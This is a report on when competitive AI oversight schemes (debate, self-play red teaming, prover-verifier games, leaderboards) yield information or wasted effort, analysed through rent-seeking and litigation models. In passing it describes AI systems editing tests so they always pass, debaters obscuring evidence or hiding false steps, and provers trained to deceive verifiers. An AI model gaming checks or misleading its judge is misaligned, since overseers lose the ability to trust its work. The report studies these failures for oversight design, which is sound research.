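# When competitive oversight of AI produces information and when it produces wasted effort

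## What competitive oversight is and what counts as wasted effort

In competitive oversight, AI systems earn rewards for beating each other, and the overseer learns from the result. Two systems may argue opposite sides of a question, one may attack another's defences, or several may trade against each other in a forecasting market. Competitive oversight is part of scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems whose work they cannot easily check. Economists have long studied similar rivalries in lawsuits, lobbying and advertising, where the parties can spend heavily on winning without making anyone else better off. Similarly, when AI systems compete for a judge's approval, their effort may uncover mistakes or may go only into beating the rival.

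### The overseer's problem

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) sorted tasks by whether a human supervisor can demonstrate or judge them. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image, and a machine can learn these by imitation. A person cannot perform other tasks, such as a robot's backflip, but can easily judge the result. With still harder tasks, the person cannot tell a good result from a bad one even after seeing it, because the behaviour is too hard to follow or the flaw is too subtle. Another system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might also be flawed, and so might the reply to that criticism.

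*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a current example of an AI agent that carries out a research project in the quantitative social sciences. The agent makes many decisions for which several choices look plausible, and it must respect rules that nobody wrote into the assignment. For instance, it should not calculate statistics for hundreds of subgroups and then build the paper around the most surprising result. Even an expert would find the finished paper and its code very hard to judge directly. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that human supervision also fails when an agent acts faster than a person can review its work.

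The problem matters most in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Nobody has to show the model how to do the task, but it learns whatever earns a high score, which may differ from what its developers wanted. Rewards are easy to produce when a program can check the result, as with a numerical answer or a formal proof, but these automatic rewards can also go wrong. Li and colleagues note that in slightly misconfigured programming exercises, AI systems often edit the tests so that they always pass, and some systems that learned this habit went on to act dishonestly in settings unrelated to code.

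If a person scores work they cannot check, the score rewards work that looks good to them. Competitive schemes try to fix this by rewarding another system for finding what the person would miss.

### Four schemes

In a debate, two AI systems receive a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A judge, either a human or another AI model and usually weaker than the debaters, then picks the winner. The debaters are rewarded only for winning, so one's gain is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge only has to rule on the last objection that stands, without surveying every destination. Debate relies on lying being harder than refuting a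 lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer unopposed. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments with human and AI judges, who were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

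In red teaming, an attacker looks for inputs that make a defender misbehave. One example is a prompt injection, an instruction planted in a web page or file that an AI agent reads while it works. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained such an attacker by self-play, in which opposing roles improve by training against each other. The attacker gets a reward for causing a valid failure, and the defenders get one for resisting the attack and completing their original task. A mix of ordinary programs and language models checks each attack against the rules, and an attack that breaks them gets no reward.

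A prover-verifier game trains one model to write solutions and a weaker one to tell correct solutions from convincing false ones. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used grade-school math problems with known answers. They randomly assigned the prover one of two roles. It received the highest reward for correct solutions that the verifier rated as convincing when its role was "helpful", and for incorrect ones rated as convincing when its role was "sneaky". The answer key determined whether a solution suited the role.

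In market-based evaluation, many contestants compete at once. In a prediction market, human or AI traders move a price that represents the probability of an event, and the outcome later determines who profits. A market scoring rule pays each trader for how much their change improved the market's forecast, so a trader who repeats the current price earns nothing. Leaderboards for AI models are loosely similar. Developers enter their models, users or automatic graders compare the answers, and the model they like best gets the top rank and the attention that comes with it. If the graders prefer a wrong answer, no later event corrects them.

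These schemes are at different stages of use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. That is a fair description of debate in its original form, but not of competitive training in general. OpenAI has used a series of red-teaming models in training every production model since GPT-5.2, and Wallace and colleagues call the GPT-Red run the largest safety training run on record for a language model. According to Li and colleagues, large-scale training for mathematical reasoning has also borrowed from debate by having one model criticise a proof and another criticise the criticism.

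### Zero-sum rewards and useful effort

A game is zero-sum when whatever one player gains, the other loses. A zero-sum contest can still benefit the overseer, who is not a player, because the sum counts only the players' gains and losses.

A novice at Go who sees a single move by AlphaZero, a program that plays far above human level, cannot judge it. Irving and colleagues suggest asking a second copy of the program for a countermove, then the first copy for a reply, and so on until the game ends and the novice can count the score. One copy's win cancels the other's loss, but the novice now has evidence about the original move that they could not have gained by studying it alone. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) makes the reverse comparison, treating any two-player zero-sum game as a debate about who wins it, but notes that few problems come in that form.

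Some experimental evidence also supports this. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk from the time of Anthropic's Claude 2 model, describes debaters whose reward depended on the judge's confidence. If the judge was 75% confident in answer A, A's debater received a small positive reward and B's debater a small negative one. Training made the debaters better at winning, including when they argued for the wrong answer, but the judge's accuracy still rose. However, the researchers were also training the judge on correct answers, so the improvement cannot be attributed entirely to the debaters.

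Whether a red-teaming game is zero-sum does not determine how good the red teaming is, since attackers have found real weaknesses in both kinds of game. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a zero-sum game in which a reward model scores the defender's response, the defender tries to raise the score and the attacker tries to lower it. OpenAI's rewards for GPT-Red are typically asymmetric, because the defender must also finish its task.

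A better test is whether the effort helps the overseer. Effort is informative if it makes the overseer's decision more accurate or reveals a real flaw. It is positional if it improves one contestant's chance of winning only by lowering a rival's, without making the decision more accurate.

Economists draw a similar distinction. In *Gordon Tullock's Critique of the Common Law*, Zywicki recounts how the economist James Buchanan separated profit-seeking from rent-seeking, which means spending resources to capture an existing prize without creating value. A manufacturer can grow rich by making a better product or by lobbying for a tariff on foreign competitors. The manufacturer is equally self-interested in both cases, but customers benefit only from the better product. Buchanan attributes the difference to the rules under which people compete. This idea applies fairly well to AI systems, since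 developers can train the same model equally hard to win under rules that reward finding errors or under rules that reward gaining approval.

### Three kinds of waste

Some of the effort opposing sides make cancels out. Gordon Tullock, the economist whose views Zywicki examines, compared lawsuits to an arms race. Each dollar one party spends raises its chance of winning and lowers the opponent's by the same amount. The opponent then spends another dollar, and the expected verdict ends up where it started. Similarly, if two debaters both polish their style and this sways the judge equally, neither gains an advantage.

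Effort can also be wasted on finding flaws that somebody has already found. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a defender that never changed, the attacks started from 1,000 different prompts but drifted towards a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns. When the defender learned alongside the attacker, the attacks were 17.8% more diverse by a measure of similarity in meaning. A repeated attack can still succeed and earn its full reward, even though the developer learns little from it. A second independent discovery is useful because it confirms that a flaw is real, but the tenth shouldn't earn the same reward as the first.

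The remaining kind of waste does harm because it misleads. In an example from Tullock, each party supplies 45% of the resources that go into a trial and the court supplies 10%, so 55% of the resources go toward the correct verdict and 45% toward the wrong one. If the judge instead runs the investigation with 90% of the resources, and each party supplies 5%, the split becomes 95% to 5%. Tullock invented these shares for illustration and admitted having no real data to support the belief that European courts, where judges do investigate, make fewer errors. The calculation also classifies resources by their purpose and ignores their effect, although a dishonest claim can prompt the other side to produce evidence that the court would otherwise never have seen.

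Misleading effort occurs in oversight experiments. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports that in consultancies between humans, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. A debater might also hide a false conclusion behind an obfuscated argument, one so long that neither the opponent nor the judge can feasibly find the faulty step. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that even a debate that verifies the right claim may manipulate how the judge interprets the evidence.

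Whether misleading effort is wasted depends on whether the overseer knows the correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues trained a "sneaky prover" only to deceive a verifier. Because they knew the correct answers, they could use each deception to train the verifier, which became harder to fool with each round.

### A worked example

A small model shows how these possibilities differ. A judge must choose between two sides, one of which is right. Let *p* be the probability that the judge picks the right side, and let *R* and *W* be the effort that the right and wrong sides spend. Suppose that

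log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *m* + *k*(*R* − *W*).

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct decision, where zero means an even chance. The number *m* measures how far the judge leans towards the truth when both sides put in equal effort, and *k* measures how strongly the judge responds to a difference in effort.

In economics, a contest success function is a rule that turns effort into a probability of winning. The effort term comes from *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989), which made success depend on the difference between the rivals' efforts. That formula contains no *m*, so equal effort always gives each side an even chance. *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle* (Hirshleifer and Osborne, 2001) modeled lawsuits in which the outcome also depends on true fault. It concluded that both justice and the cost of litigation depend on how decisive effort is relative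 to fault.

With *m* = 1, the judge is right 73% of the time when both sides put in equal effort, whether that is one unit each or a thousand, because equal efforts cancel out. If *k* is also 1 and the wrong side puts in one unit more than the right side, accuracy falls to 50%, which is no better than chance. A lead of two units lowers it to 27%. If the judge barely responds to effort, say *k* = 0.1, a lead of one unit lowers accuracy only from 73% to 71%.

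The number *m* reflects the audience's biases as well as the truth. In *Persuasion as a Contest*, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2009) derive an audience's choice from the truth, the audience's biases and the resources the rivals spend. In one version of their model, a court multiplies its prior odds of guilt by a power of the ratio between the two sides' evidence. Taking logarithms gives an equation much like the one above, with the court's prior opinion inside the constant term. If the court is prejudiced strongly enough against the correct answer, *m* is therefore negative. When *m* = −1 and both sides spend equally, the court decides correctly only 27% of the time.

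Effort is worthwhile when it raises *m* itself, for instance because arguments on either side bring facts to light. Suppose each unit of effort from either side adds 0.25 to *m*, and *k* stays at 1. If each side puts in four units, *m* rises from 1 to 3 and accuracy rises from 73% to 95%.

In this model, the overseer's gain depends on the right side's reply. A unit of effort from the right side adds 1.25 to the log-odds of a correct verdict, while a unit from the wrong side subtracts 0.75, because the facts it uncovers only partly offset its pull on the judge. If the wrong side's effort helped the judge on balance, it would lower that side's chance of winning, and a contestant trained only to win would have no reason to make it.

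That reply may take a lot of effort to produce, or there may be nobody to give it. Debate seems to guarantee that one capable model will be on the judge's side, but *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) objects that oversight matters most when nobody knows whether any of the models deserves trust. The remaining question is whether debate, red teaming, prover-verifier games and markets each resemble the case where added effort leaves accuracy at 73%, the case where it lowers accuracy, or the case where it helps the judge find the truth.

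## How a contest turns a prize into spending

Real contestants choose how much effort to make, which the worked example took as given. In economists' standard account, a contestant keeps spending as long as the next unit adds more to its expected winnings than it costs. Economists use this to calculate dissipation, the share of a prize's value that the contestants together spend trying to win it. They developed the account to explain monopolies and import licences, and later applied it to lawsuits, where two parties argue before a judge much as AI debaters do.

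### Prizes that attract spending

Mid-twentieth-century economists kept finding that monopolies and tariffs did very little measurable harm. According to Econlib's profile *Gordon Tullock*, one estimate put the loss from monopoly in the United States in the 1950s at about 0.1% of gross national product. These estimates counted the purchases customers gave up because prices were too high. They left out the extra money the remaining customers paid, because the monopolist gained what those customers lost.

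Tullock tried to explain these small numbers in *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967, reprinted 2008). According to Hillman and Long's *Rent Seeking* (2017), his answer was that the monopolist's profit is itself a prize. Rivals spend money trying to take over the monopoly, the monopolist spends money defending it, and none of this spending produces anything customers want. Theft works the same way. A successful thief only transfers property, but the time that many would-be thieves spent planning is lost. The *American Economic Review* rejected the paper because its editor did not think the resources spent on winning or destroying monopolies were significant enough.

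Krueger named rent-seeking in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974). Econlib credits her with discovering the idea independently while studying poor, heavily regulated economies. When a government limits imports, import licences become valuable, and Krueger describes how firms compete for them differently depending on how officials allocate them. If officials hand out licences in proportion to factory capacity, a firm may enlarge its factory even when part of it is idle. If they divide the licences among all the wholesalers who apply, too many small wholesalers enter the trade. If they decide case by case, firms send people to the capital, pay bribes or hire officials' relatives.

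Krueger estimated that rents of all kinds came to 7.3% of India's national income in 1964, and that import licences alone were worth about 15% of Turkey's gross national product in 1968. These figures measure the value of the prizes, not how much people spent to win them. Krueger considered the intensity of the competition difficult, if not impossible, to observe. Early work on rent-seeking assumed that competitors would spend the full value of the prize, but Tullock later doubted this because he saw far less rent-seeking than such large prizes ought to attract. Economists needed a model of the contest to work out when competitors spend the full value of the prize and when they spend only part of it.

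### Two rivals and one prize

Tullock proposed a model of a contest in 1980. *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1994) describes it as two players bidding for a political favour worth the same to both, with each paying its bid whether it wins or loses. In the version economists study most, a player's chance of winning equals its share of the total bids, as in a raffle. Tullock thought the setting resembled a court trial or any other conflict between two parties, and *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (Sorokin and Matros, 2026) treats that remark as the founding ambition of contest theory.

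Let *V* be the value of the prize, and let *x* and *y* be what the two players spend. The first player wins with probability *x*/(*x* + *y*), so its expected profit is

*V* · *x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*.

One more unit of spending adds *V* · *y*/(*x* + *y*)² to the player's expected winnings and costs 1. The player therefore stops when

*V* · *y*/(*x* + *y*)² = 1.

The other player faces the same condition with *x* and *y* swapped, so equal players spend equal amounts. Setting *y* = *x* turns the left-hand side into *V*/(4*x*), which gives *x* = *V*/4. Each player spends a quarter of the prize, and together they spend half. This is a Nash equilibrium, which means neither player can do better by changing only its own spending.

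With a prize of 100, each player spends 25, wins half the time and makes an expected profit of 25. Both would prefer to spend 1 each, because they would still win half the time and their expected profit would rise to 49. But if one of them spends 1, the other's best reply is to spend 9, which buys a 90% chance of winning and an expected profit of 81. The best reply to 9 is 21, and the best reply to 21 is almost 25. Once both spend 25, neither can gain by spending more or less.

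More rivals make the contest more wasteful. By the same calculation, each of *n* equal players spends *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*², so together they spend (*n* − 1)/*n* of the prize. The following figures are for a prize of 100.

| Equal rivals | Each spends | All spend together | Expected profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99 | 0.01 |

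As more players enter the contest, each spends less, but their total spending rises towards the full value of the prize. Lower spending by each player therefore doesn't mean that the competition is becoming milder.

Rivals spend less when they value the prize unequally. In Hillman and Long's formulas, each player's spending is proportional to their valuation. If one player values the prize at 100 and the other at 50, they spend about 22 and 11, and the first wins two times in three. Their total is 33, compared with 50 if both valued the prize at 100. With more players, those who value the prize least may not compete at all. Hillman and Long also report that uncertainty about the number of rivals lowers total spending when effort has diminishing returns. This may be one reason why real rent-seeking looks smaller than the simple model predicts.

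### How decisive effort is

In the raffle, a player who spends twice as much as its rival wins two times in three. Some judges respond more sharply than that, and others hardly respond at all. Tullock allowed for this by raising each player's spending to a power *r*, so that the chance of winning becomes

*x*^*r* / (*x*^*r* + *y*^*r*).

The raffle is the case *r* = 1. Spending twice as much as the rival gives only a 59% chance of winning when *r* is 0.5, but an 89% chance when *r* is 3. The exponent resembles *k* in the earlier worked example, but the log-odds of winning now depend on the ratio of the two efforts, whereas Hirshleifer's formula uses their difference.

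Two equal players each spend *rV*/4, as long as the exponent *r* is no greater than 2. With a prize *V* of 100, they spend 12.5 each when *r* is 0.5, 25 each when it is 1, and 50 each when it is 2, at which point their combined spending equals the prize. With a low exponent, total spending stays below the prize even when there are very many players. When *r* is 0.5, for example, it never passes 50.

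For *r* = 3, the same formula gives spending of 75 per player, or 150 in total for a prize of 100. Tullock gave this apparent overspending a good deal of attention. But a player who spent 75 for an even chance of winning 100 would lose 25 on average, and could avoid the loss by spending nothing. Baye and colleagues proved that above *r* = 2 there is an equilibrium in which the players choose their bids at random, and that average total spending never exceeds the prize. Their result also made sense of an earlier laboratory experiment with an $8 prize. When *r* was 1, participants spent an average of $2.24 each, close to the predicted $2. When *r* was 3, the mistaken formula predicted $6 each, but participants spent an average of $3.34, so each pair spent about 84% of the prize.

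As *r* grows without limit, the contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which the highest bidder wins and everyone pays their bid. No fixed pair of bids is stable. If a rival is sure to bid 40 for a prize of 100, a bid just above 40 wins. If the rival is sure to bid 100, it is better to stay out, and then the rival has no reason to bid so much. In equilibrium, two equal players each draw a bid at random, with every amount from 0 to 100 equally likely. A bid of 30 then wins 30% of the time and earns 30 on average, so it breaks even, as does every other bid. The players therefore expect no profit, and they spend 50 each on average, which together equals the prize. Hillman and Long note that the same is true of any number of equal rivals: on average, their total spending equals the prize.

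Spending in a single contest can exceed the average. In *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests*, Baye, Kovenock and De Vries calculate that total bids exceed the prize in half of two-player auctions of this kind, and in 44% when the number of players is very large. Inequality between bidders again reduces spending. If the prize is worth 100 to one bidder and 50 to the other, the stronger bidder never needs to offer more than 50, the weaker one stays out half the time, and together they spend 37.5 on average.

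The exponent therefore measures how reliably the side that puts in more effort wins, which is different from the quality of the judge. A judge who reliably picks that side draws a great deal of effort into the contest, and the verdict may still have nothing to do with which side is right.

The predictions also depend on how one side's effort changes the effectiveness of the other's. In Tullock's contest, when the leader spends more, the trailing player's next unit of spending achieves less. Sorokin and Matros call this suppression and show that it occurs under Tullock's formula for every value of the exponent. They analyse a different formula that also allows empowerment, where extra effort by the leader makes the trailing player's next unit more effective. When patents are weak, for instance, a leading firm's research can leak and help its rival. In their model, uncertainty about the rival's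 costs lowers effort under suppression and raises it under empowerment. Debate could plausibly involve either, since a long argument might obscure the reply or give the opponent more to attack.

### When the judge also investigates

Parisi (2002), in *Rent-Seeking Through Litigation*, applied Tullock's contest model to court cases. In an adversarial system, as in the United States, the parties gather the evidence and a mostly passive judge decides between them. In an inquisitorial system, common in continental Europe, the judge investigates too. Parisi treated the difference as a matter of degree, measured by a number *I* between 0 and 1. *I* is the weight of the judge's own findings in the decision, and the parties compete only over the remaining 1 − *I*.

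The model also includes the scrutiny *S* that the court applies to the parties' evidence. With stricter scrutiny, the court is more likely to discard any given piece of evidence, so the stake that depends on such evidence shrinks. Parisi leaves the exact relationship open. The simplest choice is to let *S* be the fraction of the stake *R* that scrutiny removes. Two equal litigants then compete for an effective prize of (1 − *I*)(1 − *S*)*R*, and as in any two-player raffle they spend half of it:

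*L* = (1 − *I*)(1 − *S*)*R*/2.

If the stake is 100 and there is no judicial investigation or scrutiny, the parties spend 50 between them. If scrutiny removes a fifth of the stake, they spend 20 when the judge's findings carry half the weight and 4 when those findings carry 90%. When more than two parties have competing claims, the fraction rises from one half to (*N* − 1)/*N*, as before, and Parisi concludes that courts should rely more on their own investigation in such cases.

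By Zywicki's account, Tullock was more pessimistic and predicted that lawsuits would consume about as much as was at stake. He thought estimates of American litigation costs supported this. But his total covered much more than the parties' own spending, including court buildings, judges' salaries and the time of witnesses and jurors. Zywicki adds that one party can run up the other's costs. For example, a plaintiff can question a company's senior officials for hours without paying for their time.

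Parisi allows that some of this spending can be useful. The award is zero-sum, so the efforts offset each other for the litigants, but society can still gain if the evidence helps the court decide correctly, and litigants often expose the flaws in each other's evidence. Parisi therefore looks for the value of *I* that maximises the benefit of accurate decisions minus the costs to the parties and the court. Under his assumptions, this value lies between the two pure systems. An efficient court should do more of the investigating, but the court should rely more on the parties when the evidence is so specialised that the judge's own inquiry would be costly or ineffective.

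Overseers of advanced AI tend to be in the latter position. They turn to debate because they cannot investigate the question well themselves, so *I* is low and the effective prize is large. Scrutiny may be easier to supply. When OpenAI trained GPT-Red, attacks that broke the rules earned nothing. This removed the incentive to produce invalid attacks without requiring the overseer to find the valid ones. Parisi's analysis supports this approach, since stricter scrutiny reduces the parties' spending and, by his assumption, makes each unit of their remaining effort more valuable to the court.

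The judge can also save effort by telling the parties what matters. Parisi notes that continental courts typically do not separate the gathering of evidence from the trial. Over several hearings, the judge can tell the parties which questions still seem unclear and discourage them from proving facts that other findings have made irrelevant. Under the American procedure, the parties must gather their evidence before the trial and cannot be sure what will be useful, so they collect much more than they need.

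### An experiment with doctors and patients

A laboratory experiment in Switzerland tested whether people spend less on a lawsuit when the judge has more influence. The 234 participants, most of them students in Lausanne, played doctors and patients in disputes over medical harm. The doctor chose whether to pay for extra care, which reduced the chance of harming the patient from 50% to 10%. Harm cost the patient 100 units of laboratory money, and the patient could sue for that amount. Each side then chose how much to spend on the lawsuit without seeing the other's choice, and paid that amount whether it won or lost.

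The trial was an all-pay auction with a head start. The side with the stronger case, either a careful doctor or a patient whose doctor had been careless, won unless the other side outspent it by more than a fixed margin. The margin was 20 in the adversarial version and 70 in the inquisitorial version. The larger margin represented a judge whose own findings carried more weight.

In equilibrium, the two litigants together should spend 100 minus the head start, an average of 40 each in the adversarial version and 15 each in the inquisitorial one. In the rounds without a chance to settle, participants spent an average of 53.1 in the adversarial version, or about 106 units per pair competing for 100, and 40.6 in the inquisitorial one. The larger head start did reduce spending, but by less than a quarter, compared with the more than 60% the model predicted.

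In other rounds, the parties could negotiate before the trial. Those who failed to agree spent even more, at 74.6 and 50.9 per litigant. These numbers are harder to interpret because the disputes that reached trial may have involved unusually stubborn people, or the failed negotiation may have made people angry. Participants in laboratory contests often bid above the equilibrium, perhaps because they misjudge probabilities or dislike losing. Spending in this experiment fell as people gained experience.

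Verdicts were more accurate in the inquisitorial version, where careful doctors won more of their cases and careless doctors won fewer. The model's formulas imply the same pattern, with the stronger side winning only 52% of the time with a head start of 20 and about 75% with a head start of 70. The small head start helps so little because the weaker side makes up for it by spending more, 48 on average against 32 for the stronger side. In the experiment, verdicts in the adversarial version were somewhat more accurate than the model predicts, partly because patients with weak cases spent less than predicted.

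This accuracy should not count as evidence that real inquisitorial judges find the truth. The experimenters always gave the head start to the side that deserved to win, so the imagined judge was never wrong about which side that was. Spending also could not reveal anything, because participants were buying higher bids, not evidence. The experiment does show how people respond to the incentive to outspend a rival, and it suggests that a judge's independent knowledge restrains their spending less than the equilibrium implies.

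### What effort costs a trained model

A litigant has to pay for each additional expert witness, but a language model doesn't pay for the text it produces. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token uses some of the developer's computing time. A model learns to use fewer tokens only if training rewards it for doing so. If the reward depends only on winning, the computing time used does not affect what the model learns.

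Suppose that a debater earns a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing, and that its chance of winning equals its share of the tokens both sides write. In this crude model of debate, if each token a debater writes reduces its reward by 0.001, each debater writes 250 tokens in equilibrium. If the penalty falls to 0.0001 per token, each writes 2,500. Together the debaters lose 0.5 in reward in both cases, because they write proportionally more tokens when the penalty is smaller. In Parisi's equations, too, each litigant's effort is inversely proportional to its unit cost, and total spending does not depend on that cost.

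If tokens carry no charge, an AI has no reason to stop adding them, because each one slightly raises its chance of winning and takes nothing away. This suggests that uncharged effort rises to whatever limit the developer has set, whether that is a word limit or the longest output the model can produce. Similarly, Hillman and Long report that if an all-pay auction has a low enough ceiling on bids, every bidder bids the ceiling, even though bids cost money. For example, two equal rivals for a prize of 100 would both bid 30 if that were the most the rules allowed.

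This is an inference from contest models, and this report has no measurements of trained debaters to support it. It could be wrong if long arguments make judges impatient, because extra text would then lower the chance of winning. Sorokin and Matros mention political advertising as a case where effort beyond some point can backfire. Training may also fail to find the equilibrium, since a model learns to write longer arguments only if it sometimes writes them and they win more often than its shorter ones.

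Debaters can also shift their effort to wherever it is not penalized. Many models reason privately before they answer, and a penalty on the length of the visible argument alone would not cover this reasoning. A debater might therefore use thousands of tokens to find the most persuasive hundred words. The judge could benefit from the shorter argument, but the saving in computing time would be much smaller than the argument's length suggests.

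For trained models, dissipation measured in reward is a poor guide to waste, since nobody becomes poorer when a length penalty reduces the reward. The contest uses up the developer's computing time and the judge's attention, and it can use a great deal of both even when the debaters give up no reward. If both debaters write to the limit and their extra words cancel out, each wins half the time whether the limit is 500 words or 5,000, but the judge has ten times as much to read at the higher limit.

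## When rival advocates inform a decision maker

Contest models treat a litigant's effort only as a way to improve that side's odds of winning, but it can also bring the judge new evidence. Tullock and Richard Posner, another scholar of law and economics, disagreed about which effect matters more.

Tullock objected that the adversarial procedure pays one side to mislead the court. *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2009) sums up the criticism as unnecessary duplication and too much misleading information. Posner, a federal judge and scholar, defended competition, arguing that a litigant with money at stake has a strong reason to look for evidence and find faults in the opponent's, while a judge on a fixed salary gains little from another week of investigation.

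Posner supported competition, but *Nothing But the Truth* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2008) lists him among the scholars who caution that it helps only under certain conditions. Economic models of advocacy help identify those conditions.

### Facts that nobody can forge

The most favourable models assume that parties can prove facts or keep quiet about them, but cannot forge evidence. Suppose the seller of a used car has a certified inspection score from 1 to 10. A seller with a 10 will show it, so a buyer who sees no score can conclude that it is 9 at most. A seller with a 9 will then show it too, to avoid looking worse, and the same reasoning continues down the scale. A sceptical buyer therefore learns the score from one self-interested seller, with no rival involved.

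This reasoning requires the buyer to know that the score exists and what the seller wants. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition can replace such knowledge if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Their unsophisticated decision maker believes whatever the parties prove and infers nothing from silence. When two opposed parties both know all the facts, each wants to reveal whatever the other would like to hide.

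Having several advocates helps little if they all want to hide the same thing. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) describes a policy that is equally likely to be beneficial or harmful, and two experts who almost certainly want it adopted. If each expert has a 5% chance of being unbiased, a policymaker who listens to both can make the right choice only 55% of the time. The policymaker does better by requiring the experts to commit in advance to rules for what they will report, comparing those rules, and then listening to only one expert. Each expert then has a reason to offer a more informative rule than the other's, and in every equilibrium the policymaker learns enough to choose correctly.

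### What silence reveals

Real litigants do not always know the facts, so a silent party may be hiding something or may have nothing to say. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) showed that a judge can still learn from the silence.

Suppose one fact decides a case and is equally likely to favour either side. The plaintiff has an 80% chance of being able to prove it, the defendant has a 20% chance, and each will present it only if it helps their side. Both sides will then stay silent in 20% of the cases where the fact favours the plaintiff and 80% of the cases where it favours the defendant. The judge should therefore rule for the defendant when neither side presents the fact, and by doing so will be wrong in 10% of all cases. A judge who investigates alone, finding the fact half the time and guessing otherwise, will be wrong in 25%.

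The investigating judge in this example is as well informed as the two parties are on average, but still does worse. Shin explains that improving a party's information brings increasing returns, while improving the judge's own information does not. A better-informed plaintiff proves more facts, and the plaintiff's silence also becomes stronger evidence against the plaintiff's case. But to use that evidence, the judge has to know which party was likely to have the fact. A judge who tosses a coin whenever both sides are silent is wrong in 25% of cases, which removes the advantage over the investigating judge.

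*Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making in the Absence of Successful Fact Finding* (Block and Parker, 2000) examined cases in which the decisive fact stayed hidden. Contrary to Shin's prediction, decisions in these cases were more accurate under the inquisitorial procedure than under the adversarial one. Decision makers in the adversarial procedure more often split the disputed sum equally, perhaps because they found the silence hard to interpret.

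### Paying one investigator to search both sides

Somebody also has to look for the evidence. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, consider how to pay investigators when the final decision is easier to verify than the information behind it, so that pay must depend on the decision. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, explain why this works badly with a single investigator. Evidence for a proposal and evidence against it cancel out, so an investigator who finds both earns the same as one who finds neither.

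Suppose that a search for the advantages of a proposal and a search for its disadvantages each cost 1 and each have a 40% chance of success. A single investigator earns a bonus if the findings move the decision away from the status quo. One search earns the bonus 40% of the time. Two searches earn it 48% of the time, because in 16% of cases both succeed and the findings cancel. The second search adds 8 percentage points, so the investigator gains from doing it only if the bonus is at least 12.5. At that bonus, the average payment is 6 for work that costs 2. A bonus for keeping the status quo would not solve the problem, since the investigator could earn it by doing nothing.

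Suppose two advocates each do one search, and each earns a bonus only when the decision goes their way. Each succeeds 24% of the time, so a bonus of about 4.2 covers the cost of searching, and the average total payment is 2. This supports Posner's side of the dispute, because the rivalry gives both advocates a reason to search at a third of the price.

The argument carries over to AI training, where the reward often depends on a judge's verdict. The saving in pay matters little there, because large rewards cost a developer nothing. But the incentive is still weak, because a model rewarded for getting its answer approved gains little by also looking for evidence against it.

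### Why rival tests can reveal everything

In another family of models, which economists call Bayesian persuasion, advocates choose which tests to run and cannot hide the results. A lobbyist might commission a study, or a prosecutor might order a forensic examination.

Suppose a judge thinks there is a 30% chance that a defendant is guilty, and convicts if the probability reaches 60%. A prosecutor acting alone can choose a test that is positive for every guilty defendant and for two in seven innocent ones. A positive result raises the probability of guilt to exactly 60%. The judge therefore convicts half of all defendants, although only 30% are guilty.

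The defence can defeat this strategy with a very weak test, such as one that independently detects 1% of guilty defendants and never accuses an innocent one. When the test detects nothing, as is usual, the probability of guilt falls from 60% to 59.8% and the judge acquits. The conviction rate drops to 0.3%. The prosecutor would have done better with a perfect test, which gives a conviction rate of 30% whatever the defence does.

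Ravindran and Cui (2022), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, prove that with two possible states, such as guilty and innocent, every equilibrium reveals the truth unless the advocates are indifferent to what the judge learns. Either side can run a perfect test and guarantee itself the payoff it gets when the truth is revealed. Because the game is zero-sum, neither can get more than that in equilibrium. If any doubt remained, one side could get more by choosing a test with results extreme enough to turn that doubt to its advantage, so no doubt can remain.

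The theorem assumes that tests are free and can be as accurate as the advocate likes. It also assumes that the judge sees which tests each side chose and updates correctly on the results. Ravindran and Cui find that zero-sum competition can leave the judge with less information than before when only a very limited set of tests is available. A version of the result still holds if each side has a single imperfect test but can repeat it as often as it wants. An overseer who turns to debate because no decisive test exists has little reason to rely on this theorem.

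### When parties can fake or hide evidence

Emons and Fluet drop the assumption that nobody can forge evidence. In their model, a plaintiff and a defendant both know how much the defendant owes, while the judge knows only the average for such cases. Testifying has a fixed cost, γ, and exaggerating by *d* adds *d*²/2, for instance because expert witnesses may charge more for larger distortions.

Emons and Fluet look for the lowest-cost equilibrium in which testimony reveals the truth. If the true amount is within γ of the average, neither side testifies and the judge awards the average. If it is more than γ above the average, only the plaintiff testifies, and overstates it. If it is more than γ below, only the defendant testifies, and understates it. The judge expects the distortion and corrects for it.

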